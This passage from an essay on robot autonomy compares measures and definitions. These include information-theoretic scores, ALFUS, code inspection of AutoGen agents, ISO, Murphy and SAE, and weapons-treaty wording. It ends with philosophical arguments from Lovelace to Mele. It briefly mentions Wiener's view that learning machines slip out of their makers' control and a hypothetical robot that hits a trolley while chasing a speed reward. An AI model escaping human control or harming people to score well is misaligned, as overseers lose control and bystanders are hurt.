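The two programs do differ in how much someone has to write. The table needs 16 routes of 4 bits each, or 64 bits. With 20 junctions there are 1,048,576 layouts and each route takes 20 bits, so the table grows to about 21 million bits. A person who worked out one route every ten seconds would need about four months without a break to fill it. The planner's code stays the same length because it runs the same search on a bigger map.

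Length alone is still a poor measure of what people left open. Suppose the building's owner paints an arrow at each junction pointing the correct way. A programmer can then write "turn the way the arrow points", which is shorter than the planner and works for any number of junctions. The programmer has still chosen the response to left and right arrows in advance, much as the programmers of the robot with the charging dock chose a response to every position. Trained policies have the opposite problem, because they can contain billions of parameters that nobody chose individually.

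A better measure would use records of how people made the robot. An auditor could sample situations and count those for which somebody had chosen the action beforehand. The table would score 16 out of 16 and the planner 0 out of 16. If demonstrators had recorded the correct route in 10 of the layouts, a policy trained on their recordings would score 10 out of 16, even if it drove correctly in all of them.

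The auditor would have to decide whether behaviour fixed by training counts as specified. If it does, the trained policy's score rises to 16 out of 16, because training determined its response to every map. General rules are also hard to count. A programmer who writes "keep right in corridors" has arguably chosen the action for every corridor, even those they have never seen, but a planner's penalty for gravel is a general rule too. Somewhere between these two examples, the robot has to work out so much from the rule that it no longer makes sense to say a person chose the action, though any exact boundary would be somewhat arbitrary.

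### Independence from the surroundings

Researchers who study simple simulated agents proposed numerical measures of autonomy long before the taxonomy. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) measured how much information a system's current state, *S*, gives about its next state, *S*′. They recommend the simpler version of their measure, *A*\* = *I*(*S*′; *S*), for a system that fully controls its environment. For a system that cannot influence its environment at all, they first discount whatever the environment's history, *E*, already explains, which gives *A* = *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*).

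The robot at the four junctions cannot influence the layout, so the discounted version is appropriate. The robot's state here is the list of turns in its memory. The planner's list varies from trip to trip but stays the same during a trip, so *A*\* is 4 bits. But an observer who knows the layout can work out the list, so *A* is 0. The script scores 0 on both because its list never varies. A robot that flips four coins before it leaves and stores the results scores 4 bits on both.

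The discounted measure therefore gives the planner the same score as the script and rates the robot that ignores its map as the most autonomous. This would be a strange result for non-deterministic autonomy, but Bertschinger and colleagues were measuring independence from the surroundings, not from the designers. The planner's route depends entirely on its surroundings, which is why nobody had to specify it.

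Simulations by Albantakis show the same effect with less extreme agents. She evolved small neural networks to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns, with 50 final agents in each of three conditions. The symbols were fixed in one condition and random in the other two, where the agents had to remember what each symbol meant. The discounted measure, which accounted for four past sensor readings, was close to 0 bits with fixed symbols and about 1 bit with random ones. Albantakis thinks this bit probably represents the agents' memory of their environment and might disappear if the measure included more past readings. She warns that with a long enough history, the measure may pick up only random noise inside the agent.

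In a research report also titled *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) likewise found a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory. Memory can free a robot from depending on its current sensor readings, but a robot can store a script as easily as a route it has planned.

Credit for a system's next state cannot always be divided between the system and its surroundings. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives the example of the XOR function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a robot keeps a 0 or a 1 in memory and sees a light that is on or off, and its next state is the XOR of the two. If both inputs are random, neither alone helps predict the next state, but together they determine it completely. *A*\* is then 0 and *A* is 1 bit, and there is no good reason to attribute that bit to the robot alone.

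*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) proposed a measure of autonomy based on prediction. A variable has high "G-autonomy" if adding its own past improves predictions of its future made from the past of external variables. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later argued for a revised version of the measure.

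G-autonomy can rank robots in almost the reverse of the order that non-deterministic autonomy requires. Suppose a security robot patrols a corridor by a script that alternates left and right turns. Its past turns predict its next one very well, and nothing in the corridor improves the prediction, so its G-autonomy should be high. If a new program lets the robot choose its turns in response to noises, its past turns predict the next one less well and its G-autonomy should fall, even though its designers now specify less of its path.

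Other measures are based on what happens inside the agent. Researchers set the agent to each of its possible internal states, including ones it would never normally enter, and record what it does next. This can separate causes from correlations, which is difficult from observation alone when the agent and its environment influence each other. In Albantakis's simulations, the observational measure depended very little on how an agent's network worked, while a causal version varied considerably among agents evolved for the same task. She concludes that two systems that behave equivalently may differ widely in autonomy.

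Such a test could probably distinguish the planner from the table, because the two programs pass through different internal states. But it would not show who made the choices, because if an engineer copied one of the evolved networks connection by connection, the copy would have the same causal score as the original.

### Scoring missions and code

Engineers who have to compare real machines have tried more practical scores. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the work of a group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ALFUS rates a machine by the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans. The group wanted all three because independence alone does not make a machine highly autonomous. A washing machine, for example, needs no human help during a wash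 cycle.

Unlike the information measures, two of the framework's many metrics come close to measuring how much people specified in advance. They are the portion of the mission plan that people generate beforehand and the percentage of the mission that the machine can perform without such a plan. On a Perseverance drive, the first would cover the waypoints and keep-out zones, and the second would cover the path that the rover finds between them.

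The two metrics are also rather loosely defined. The first appears under human planning time divided by mission time, which is a different quantity from the portion of the plan. A team could spend months writing a planner without planning any part of a particular mission. ALFUS puts the first metric under independence from humans and the second under mission complexity, so an overall score would mix advance specification with how often an operator intervenes and how many vehicles take part. The group described the framework as unfinished and left several scales "to be defined".

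ALFUS measures environmental complexity by dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number of correct ones. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. In the junction example, only one of the 16 routes through the four junctions is correct, so the ratio is 16, and log₂ 16 gives the 4 bits of information in the planner's route. The ratio would also be 16 for a robot running a script, because it depends on the building, not on how the robot responds to it.

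Inspecting the code is a more direct way to examine what people wrote. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tried this on software agents without running them, which is cheaper and avoids the risk that an agent causes harm during a test. It covered ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework that lets language models use tools and exchange messages. Three raters scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how its agents interact, how often it consults a human, and how easily people can monitor it.

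How the agents interact is the attribute closest to non-deterministic autonomy. An application scores low if its developer fixed the interaction in advance, in the middle if the interaction is flexible but must end after a set number of rounds, and high if it is flexible and has no such limit. Two of the ten applications scored low, five in the middle and three high.

The raters also agreed most on this attribute. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.67, compared with 0.64 overall and 0.30 for the range of actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the possible actions hard to establish from the code. These figures are rough because they come from ten applications.

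The raters probably agreed on interaction partly because the check was simple. They mainly looked at whether the developer had set a maximum number of rounds. An application limited to 1,000 rounds would score in the middle and one with no limit would score high, even if both always finished in five rounds. The score therefore depends more on how long the agents may continue than on who chose their steps.

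Cihon and colleagues list another scale, from the software company LangChain, that fits the idea better. At the bottom, people write every step as code. Further up, a language model generates steps and decides which actions to take from a set that people provide. At the top, the set of actions is unlimited. A version for robots could range from a script, to a planner with a fixed list of moves, to a system that devises new kinds of movement.

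An inspector who read the code of the two junction robots would immediately see that one contains 16 finished routes and the other a search procedure. A trained policy would be much harder to inspect. Cihon and colleagues left out attributes that depend on the language model itself, such as how specific its goals are, but in a robot controlled by a neural network, most of the behaviour comes from the trained parameters. The inspector would need to see the demonstrations, the reward function and the rules for discarding recordings. A company that publishes its robot's code may well keep all three private.

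## Which definitions of autonomy include behaviour fixed in advance?

Many definitions of autonomy depend only on whether a person intervenes while the robot works. By those definitions, a robot running a script can be autonomous, and a company can call its robot autonomous without showing anyone its code or training data. Other definitions exclude scripted robots because people planned their actions beforehand. The definitions differ partly because people use them for different purposes, such as deciding which weapons a treaty should cover or choosing a robot's sensors.

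### No operator, with or without sensing

The least demanding definitions depend only on how much the operator is involved. *Autonomy*, a survey of work in human-robot interaction, describes one for mobile robots called neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can go without anyone's attention. It also reproduces Tom Sheridan's ten-level scale. At level 1 the human does everything, at level 5 the computer carries out an action if the human approves, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

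Neglect tolerance doesn't require the robot to sense anything. Suppose a factory arm repeats one scripted weld for an eight-hour shift, while a kitchen robot with a learned policy gets stuck every ten minutes and needs help. If we extend the measure to robots that stay in one place, the arm has 48 times the neglect tolerance of the kitchen robot. This comparison would help a manager decide how many robots one person can supervise, but it doesn't measure how much either robot works out for itself. It is less clear whether the arm meets Sheridan's level 10, because it acts without consulting anyone but arguably decides nothing.

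ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard ISO 8373, defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Whether a scripted arm qualifies depends on what counts as sensing. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision that keeps the definition, distinguishes sensors that measure the robot's own state, such as the angle of a joint, from sensors that measure its surroundings, such as cameras. The definition of autonomy mentions neither kind. If joint sensors are enough, an arm that uses them to correct its motors qualifies, even if it would go through its welding motions when a part is missing.

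The rest of the vocabulary supports this broad reading. It defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", and the draft lists industrial robots as one class of robot. An industrial robot must therefore have some autonomy, even if it only ever repeats one movement. A remotely operated arm is classed only as a "robotic device". The standard thus uses autonomy mainly to separate robots from remote-controlled machines, so a robot that follows a script and one that plans its own actions both count as having some autonomy.

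The draft's list of operating modes comes closer to separating them. In automatic mode a robot executes programmed tasks, and in autonomous mode it accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention. But the welding arm fits both descriptions. A note on the definition of autonomy is more useful, because it suggests judging the degree of autonomy by the quality of the robot's decision-making as well as its independence from people. The arm would rate high on independence and low on decision-making, and the note doesn't explain how to combine the two.

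### Murphy's four aspects

Murphy contrasts automation and autonomy on four aspects. She classifies factory arms as automation because they perform pre-programmed actions and neither sense the world nor reason about it. She classifies Mars robots as autonomous because they make decisions in real time in surroundings that people can only estimate.

| Aspect | Automation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Carries out a plan, perhaps the same one for ever | Constantly generates new plans |
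| Actions | Engineers can model the system deterministically | The system is too complex for that |
| Models | The model contains everything relevant (closed world) | The model is only partly correct (open world) |
| Knowledge representation | Signals, such as a sensor's voltage | Symbols or labels, such as "crate" |

The two junction robots that always take the same routes differ in the aspect of models. One uses a table of routes that covers 16 layouts, and the other uses a planner. If the owner builds a seventeenth layout, the correct route will still be one of the same 16 routes, but the table has no entry for that layout. The planner searches the new map. By Murphy's account, the table therefore belongs to a closed world.

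The same machine can also count as autonomous on one aspect and automated on another. The courtyard planner generates its own route and labels squares as gravel or grass, which puts it under autonomy. But its calculations fit on a sheet of paper, so its actions put it under automation. Murphy tells designers that they will probably use ideas from both automation and autonomy.

Murphy also says that any robot may replan when something unexpected happens, but "it cannot go beyond what it was programmed to do". This limit must be compatible with autonomy, since otherwise her own Mars robots wouldn't count as autonomous. She takes "self-governing" in a mechanical sense, which recalls the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The builder of a governor fixes its every response. Murphy's definition thus allows people to fix the costs and the safety limits. They can also fix the goal,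 because she describes autonomy as maximising success at a specific goal or mission. The definition excludes a robot that only repeats a plan people made for a world they assumed they knew completely.

This definition is most useful before anyone builds the robot. Murphy warns that adding software later may not be enough to make a robot autonomous, because autonomy requires rich sensing and the body may lack the space or electrical power for new sensors. ISO's definition arguably already covers a blind welding arm, so it would not help an engineer decide whether to fit a camera.

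### Discounting what the designer knew

Under a stricter criterion found in AI textbooks, a robot lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on what its designer knew beforehand instead of on what it perceives and learns.

Suppose the designer of the courtyard robot set the planner's cost for gravel at 3, but wheel wear makes the true cost 5. Whenever a crate blocks its way, the robot drives north over the gravel. A robot that measured its own wheel wear would raise its estimate of the cost, and would switch to the grass once the estimate passed 4. Both robots generate their own plans, so Murphy's aspect of plans doesn't distinguish them. By the stricter criterion, the robot that corrects its designer's mistake has more autonomy.

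If the designer had written 5 from the start, the planner would have crossed the grass on the first day without learning anything. By this criterion, it would count as less autonomous than the robot that learned by damaging its wheels. A robot is thus rated more autonomous for discovering things its designer could have written down. The criterion makes more sense as advice for places the designer can't know well than as a way to rank finished robots.

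### Why SAE avoids the word

SAE International, the engineering association that defined the levels of driving automation, avoids the word "autonomous". The 2021 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, usually called J3016, still seems to be current. The association's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2022), describes it as the fourth revision of a document first published in 2014.

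Ordinary speakers, state laws and the industry all use "autonomous" differently, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). The review by Kim and colleagues shows that the human-robot interaction literature also uses the term inconsistently. SAE prefers to apply "automated" to the task rather than the vehicle, because a car can have a driving feature that is switched off.

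The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) gives a different reason for not calling a vehicle autonomous, which is that even a highly independent vehicle depends on communication and cooperation with outside entities. Independence of this kind has little to do with how much a machine decides. By the same standard, the Perseverance rover would not be autonomous, because it depends on instructions from Earth, but a land mine would qualify because it communicates with nobody.

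An interviewee in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering objects to calling a vehicle autonomous because the word could suggest that the vehicle has its own decision-making process, almost a form of self-governance. Of the reasons for rejecting the word, this is the closest to the question of behaviour fixed in advance. Murphy and SAE's engineers could agree completely about what the car's software does and still disagree about the word. She accepts it because she takes self-governance in the mechanical sense, while they seem to reject it because the public may take self-governance in the human sense.

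J3016 instead classifies features by how much of the driving task they perform and what remains for the driver. At levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete task while engaged. A feature that only warns the driver is outside the classification, because it neither drives nor changes the driver's role. The levels make clear who should be driving, but two cars can have the same level even if programmers wrote one car's response to stop signs by hand and the other car learned its response from recordings.

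### Weapons that choose within a category

Governments need a definition because a treaty has to state which weapons it covers. The 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems for more than a decade. In early September 2026 their expert group adopted a non-binding text describing these weapons, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November the states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

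GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes similar wording from the adopted description. A weapon can therefore be autonomous in this sense even if programmers fixed its behaviour in advance by writing every rule it follows.

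*Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts land mines as autonomous weapons because, once armed, they work independently through a trigger. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as acting on sensor information and predefined target characteristics, and notes that not all of them use artificial intelligence. It doesn't mention mines in this connection, but a mine with a pressure plate that responds to anything above a certain weight fits that description.

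Adding the verb "identify" to the definition makes it less certain that a mine meets it. A version from 2025 covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. The draft of December 2025 includes "identify", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reports a dispute over the term. A mine arguably selects a victim when it explodes under one person and not under another, but it is much harder to argue that it identifies anyone, since its plate registers only pressure. The December draft also leaves room to exclude certain types of system later, and the convention already has a protocol on mines.

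Shortly before the group adopted its report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the group understood the description to depend on what a weapon can do, according to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript. He added that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the description by calling a weapon just a sentry.

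The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that people have chosen. Suppose an officer sends a drone into a valley to attack any tank of a certain type. The drone determines which tanks to attack, so it counts as autonomous. If the officer instead limits the drone to a particular formation of six tanks that the officer has identified, the chair's explanation implies that the drone can fall outside the description.

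This distinction is closer to non-deterministic autonomy than anything in ISO 8373, because it depends on whether people chose the individual targets before the attack. It is also narrower, because it concerns only the choice of targets. If a drone finds its own way to the six tanks and avoids obstacles nobody specified in advance, much of its behaviour is decided at runtime, but the officer has already chosen the targets, which is the decision that matters most to the diplomats.

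The draft of December 2025 addressed other kinds of openness through restrictions on use. It prohibited using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. It also called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission. Perseverance's tilt limit, which only engineers on Earth have raised, is a civilian example of such a parameter.

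The adopted report seems to contain a similar provision, because Turkey put on record that one paragraph still allows autonomous functions, such as navigation, within parameters a person has already authorised. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The removal of design and development matters here because people fix a weapon's behaviour at those stages. Some of the substance seems to have survived, since the chair, in an unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, describes measures for different stages of a weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's anticipated effects in different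 circumstances.

### Five machines

The table applies four of these definitions, and non-deterministic autonomy, to five machines. Murphy herself gives the verdicts on factory arms and Mars robots. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions, and some are open to argument. In the table, the vacuum is a simple model that turns away from whatever it bumps into, and the robot with the generalist policy does not learn while it runs.

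| Machine | Neglect tolerance | ISO: autonomous? | Murphy | Autonomy after discounting the designer's knowledge | Non-deterministic autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted factory arm | High | Yes, if joint sensors count | Automation | None | Low |
| Land mine | Very high | Yes, but not a robot | Mostly automation | None | Low |
| Robot vacuum | High | Yes | Mixed | Very little | Low to middling |
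| Rover with a planner | High during a drive | Yes | Autonomy | Some, because it maps the ground itself | High for the route |
| Robot with a generalist policy | Depends on how often it fails | Yes | Mostly autonomy | Depends on whose knowledge the training data contains | Low if training counts as specification, otherwise high |

The entries in ISO's column are nearly all the same, which is reasonable for a vocabulary that has to cover every robot on the market. A mine meets ISO's definition of autonomy because it performs its intended task based on sensing and without human intervention. It doesn't meet ISO's definition of a robot, which requires a machine to move itself or to handle or position things.

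The mine scores low for non-deterministic autonomy because its designers fixed the only thing it can do, which is explode under sufficient pressure. Nobody knows in advance whom it will kill or when, and weapons policy has good reason to consider that too. In Murphy's terms, the mine uses a closed-world model in which anything heavy enough is an enemy, and that model is false in the field where the mine is laid. If a farmer steps on it, the mine does what its designers built it to do but not what they intended, which is how Murphy describes a functional failure.

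The vacuum falls between the categories because it acts in an open world without making plans. Its programmers specified its response to every bump, but not its path around a particular living room. A vacuum that maps the flat and plans its cleaning would be more like the rover on Murphy's aspects, but its entry under ISO would stay the same. Customers would probably notice the difference, since the simple vacuum may clean one corner five times and miss another.

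The generalist policy causes the most disagreement, because the definitions come from a time when engineers either wrote a robot's responses or wrote a planner to find them. Murphy's aspect of knowledge representation is hard to apply to it, because the robot receives instructions in words, which are symbols, but the network represents everything as numbers. It is also unclear whether the policy plans, because it can respond sensibly to a crate it has never seen without computing a complete route.

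If a definition of autonomy discounts the designer's knowledge, how autonomous the policy looks depends on who counts as a designer. People who record demonstrations are designers in the sense used here, and what the policy has learned from their recordings is largely their knowledge. If only the developers count, the policy looks highly autonomous, because it has learned most of what it can do from data. Data from the robot's own earlier runs is harder to classify, because people chose which runs to keep.

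The last column of the table also has two answers for this robot. Counting training as specification groups it with the factory arm, which hides a difference that matters in practice. An engineer can read the arm's script and list every movement it will make, but nobody can do that with a policy of five billion parameters.

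## Does having been designed rule out autonomy?

An engineer who can't list what a policy of five billion parameters will do may still feel that its behaviour belongs to the people who made it. The same thought applies to every robot, however little its designers specified. It supports a short argument that no robot is ever autonomous:

1. A robot's actions follow from its program and its surroundings.
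2. The robot chose neither of these, and other people made the program.
3. If an agent's actions follow entirely from things it did not choose, the actions are not its own.
4. So a robot's actions are never its own.

The argument applies to planners as well as scripts. A planner may find a route that nobody foresaw, but it uses a search procedure and rules for scoring routes that somebody wrote. Adding chance doesn't make the robot more autonomous either. If a robot turns left because an atom decayed, it did not choose the decay, so the turn is no more its own than a scripted turn would be.

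The claim that other people made a robot's program becomes doubtful when the robot learns. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether an agent must have chosen whatever its actions follow from to be autonomous, which is doubtful for any agent, including a person.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace made an early version of the argument in an 1842 memoir about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

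Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in several ways in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect originality from a machine, but did not prove it impossible. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine can exist.

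Some people take Lovelace's point to be that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had rushed his calculations of what they would do. He thought people who denied that machines could surprise us were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

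A robot that surprises its designer shows that designers don't always know what they have built, but the surprise doesn't make the behaviour the robot's own. The reactive robot that shuttled back and forth between two crates would also surprise its designer, and nobody would call the loop the robot's own idea.

Turing asked who could be certain that their "original work" had not simply grown from a seed planted by their teachers. If learning from others rules out originality, few people have ever been original.

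Turing also proposed a machine that would not get its whole program from people. Programmers would simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's and then educate it, partly with signals for reward and punishment. A reward signal would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, much as in reinforcement learning today. Turing thought that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. The programmers would supply the machine's initial state and education, but they would not have to choose its other experience. Once the program includes what the machine has learned, it is only partly the work of people.

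### Wiener and Samuel on a machine that plays checkers

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed to existing checkers (draughts) programs that learned, and could clearly beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that their makers no longer had completely effective control over them.

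Wiener described two kinds of game-playing machine. The simpler kind scores each possible move with fixed weights for factors such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move. The learning kind stops from time to time, goes through past games, and looks for the weights that best fit those that were won.

Suppose a machine scores a move as *p* + *wm*, where *p* is the gain in pieces, *m* is the gain in mobility, and *w* is a weight that starts at 1. One move wins a piece but loses two units of mobility, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1. Another wins no piece but gains one unit of mobility, so it scores 1, and the machine plays it. After reviewing past games, the machine lowers *w* to 0.2. The capture now scores 0.6 and the other move 0.2, so the machine takes the piece.

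The programmer chose the two factors and the rule for changing *w*, but the value 0.2 came from the games. Different opponents might have pushed *w* only as far as 0.5, and the machine would still decline the capture.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a well-known checkers program that learned, disagreed with Wiener in the journal *Science* that September. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that the machine derives by following the programmer's rules.

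Samuel and Wiener could agree on every step of the example. For Samuel, the programmer "put in" whatever follows from the rules, even when it also depends on games the programmer never saw. On this broad reading, only a malfunction could count against his view. Wiener was more concerned with control. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but thought they might do so too late to stop it. A programmer can therefore give a machine the goal of winning without being able to control the tactics it uses.

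The disagreement seems to have lasted. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier and more optimistic paper by Wiener. He called the paper level-headed and contrasted it with later ones such as the 1960 article.

Samuel also wrote that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently expected readers to find both options absurd. Many scientists and philosophers would accept something close to the second, though not all of them would agree that mechanical actions make the will an illusion.

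### The same argument applied to people

Nobody chooses their genes, parents or first language. If a person's actions follow from these and later circumstances, the argument about robots applies almost unchanged to people. Kim and colleagues mention Friedrich Nietzsche's view that a person is autonomous only if self-causing, and note that arguably no agent then qualifies, because every event has past causes.

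People aren't exempt from this conclusion just because no list of rules could tell them what to do in every situation. Turing agreed that no such list is possible, but he distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People can lack a complete set of rules of conduct while their actions are still fixed by complete laws of behaviour, just as a learned policy's outputs follow from arithmetic even though it contains no rule about crates.

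Quantum indeterminacy is another reason to doubt that human actions are fixed. Covrigaru and Lindsay reply in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991) that scientists generally assume quantum effects are irrelevant to the large-scale behaviour of animals and computers. Even if that assumption is wrong, a random event is not a choice, whether it happens in a person's neuron or in a robot.

Engineers design a robot for their own ends, while nobody ordinarily designs a child's genes. This difference could rule out autonomy for robots but not for humans only if it matters that somebody intended the result. But parents and teachers also shape children on purpose, and most people don't think a good upbringing makes a child's later actions any less the child's own.

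### Frankfurt's desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an account of autonomy that doesn't depend on origins. People have first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, and some also have second-order desires about which desires to have and act on. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to act on that desire. When he takes it anyway, he acts on a desire he does not accept as his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it. A third addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, and Frankfurt called him a wanton.

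The willing addict may not have chosen his craving or his approval of it. Frankfurt thinks the addict still owns his action if, when he acts, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. Frankfurt therefore rejects the third step of the argument about robots, because he thinks an agent can own an action without having chosen everything it follows from.

This doesn't make existing robots autonomous. The delivery robot that hits a trolley because the short route scores higher is at best what Frankfurt calls a wanton, since it has nothing that approves or disapproves of its reward function. A programmer could add a second program that lowers the weight on speed whenever people nearby step back. One process would then regulate another, but that is weak grounds for saying that the robot wants to be less hasty. On Frankfurt's account, the obstacle to its autonomy is that it may have no desires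 at all, and this obstacle would be just as serious if the robot had assembled itself by accident.

The account also has a well-known weakness. If a first-order desire can fail to be truly mine, a second-order desire presumably can too, and adding a third level only repeats the problem there. Kim and colleagues describe a related view on which people don't have to endorse their actions completely, but must be able to revise their decisions through moral reasoning. But a sufficiently skilled designer could install that ability as well as the arrangement of desires.

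### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom used this possibility to attack Frankfurt's view and others like it. His argument concerns moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In each case, Plum meets the conditions that philosophers such as Frankfurt have proposed. He acts in character, wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and can respond to reasons, including moral ones.

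The last column of the table adds the closest comparison with a robot, which is not part of Pereboom's argument.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists alter his brain remotely just as he starts to deliberate | An operator intervenes at runtime |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Programmers write the behaviour beforehand |
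| 3 | His family and community trained him before he could resist | People train a policy |
| 4 | Ordinary causes produced his character in a deterministic universe | Nobody designs the agent |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. The second case mainly adds a delay between what the neuroscientists do and the murder, and a delay doesn't seem to make Plum responsible. In the third case, a community uses training to do what the neuroscientists did with technology. In the fourth, nobody manipulates Plum, but causes beyond his control still determine his decision, and Pereboom thinks that this is why Plum was not responsible in the other cases. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. If determinism is true, causes beyond people's control determine everyone's decisions in the same way.

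Some philosophers reject the conclusion and argue that Plum is responsible in all four cases. Michael McKenna, who called this the hard-line reply, recommends starting from the ordinary man in the fourth case. Most people hold ordinary killers responsible, and they would need more reason to stop than the possibility that determinism is true. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, that judgement also applies to the man whose brain the neuroscientists alter. Frankfurt similarly held that when a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, the resulting person is responsible for what that character leads to.

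The hard-line reply is consistent, but it implies that a man is to blame for a decision that somebody else produced in him moments earlier. Many readers will find this hard to accept, even if they can't say what would have to be different.

The alternative, which McKenna called the soft-line reply, is to find a relevant difference between cases in the sequence. The most promising place to look is between the first two, because a sudden intervention bypasses a person's existing way of thinking, while someone who has lived with a character for decades has had time to test and revise it. But Pereboom could drop the first case and start from the second, where the programming happens before Plum has any way of thinking to bypass.

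Another possible difference between the cases is that other agents control Plum in the first three and nobody does in the fourth. To test this, Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance, without a designer. If Plum still seems not responsible, the intention behind the manipulation was not what excused him.

### Mele's zygote

Alfred Mele's zygote argument leaves even less room for a relevant difference. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her complete knowledge of the universe's state and laws to arrange the atoms of a zygote in a woman, Mary, so that it grows into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally, deliberates rationally and has excellent self-control. Thirty years later he judges that a certain action is best, performs it, and causes the event Diana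 wanted.

The argument has two premises. The first is that the way Diana produced Ernie's zygote prevents him from acting freely or being responsible for what he does. The second is that his zygote does not differ from a normal zygote in a deterministic universe in any way that matters for freedom and responsibility. Together they imply that nobody acts freely in such a universe. Mele did not claim that the argument settles the matter, because he was unsure whether to accept the first premise.

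Because Diana never touches Ernie's brain after conception, a soft-line reply has to rely on her intention rather than on any interruption of his life. Suppose that in an otherwise identical universe without Diana, a lightning strike happens to arrange a zygote in exactly the same way. That zygote grows into a man with the same thoughts, friends and habits of self-criticism. If he is free and Ernie is not, the difference is something neither man could discover by examining himself. This counts in favour of the hard-line reply, at least for agents who have a full life between their design and their actions.

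| Position | Premise it rejects | What follows for a designed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel | That human actions follow mechanically from earlier causes | Machines only carry out people's intentions |
| Frankfurt and the hard-line reply | That Plum in the first case, or Ernie, is not responsible | Design alone excludes nothing |
| The soft-line reply | That designed and ordinary agents don't differ in any relevant way | It depends on how and why somebody designed the agent |
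| Pereboom | None of the premises in his four-case argument | People and machines both lack the control that blame requires |

Only Samuel's position and some soft-line replies treat the robot differently from a person because people made it. Pereboom's argument applies equally to both, and even he doesn't deny that people deliberate and act for reasons. A robot could fail his test and still work out a great deal for itself. Passing it wouldn't help a robot much either if the robot lacked Ernie's mental life. In these cases, the designed man has everything else an ordinary person has, which isolates the effect of having a designer.

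### More than one goal to choose from

Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that autonomy depends on which kinds of goals a system has and whether it can select among them, rather than on where the goals came from. They start from the intuition that a dog is autonomous and a chess computer is not, even though both may be deterministic. The chess computer tries to win, but it can't do anything else.

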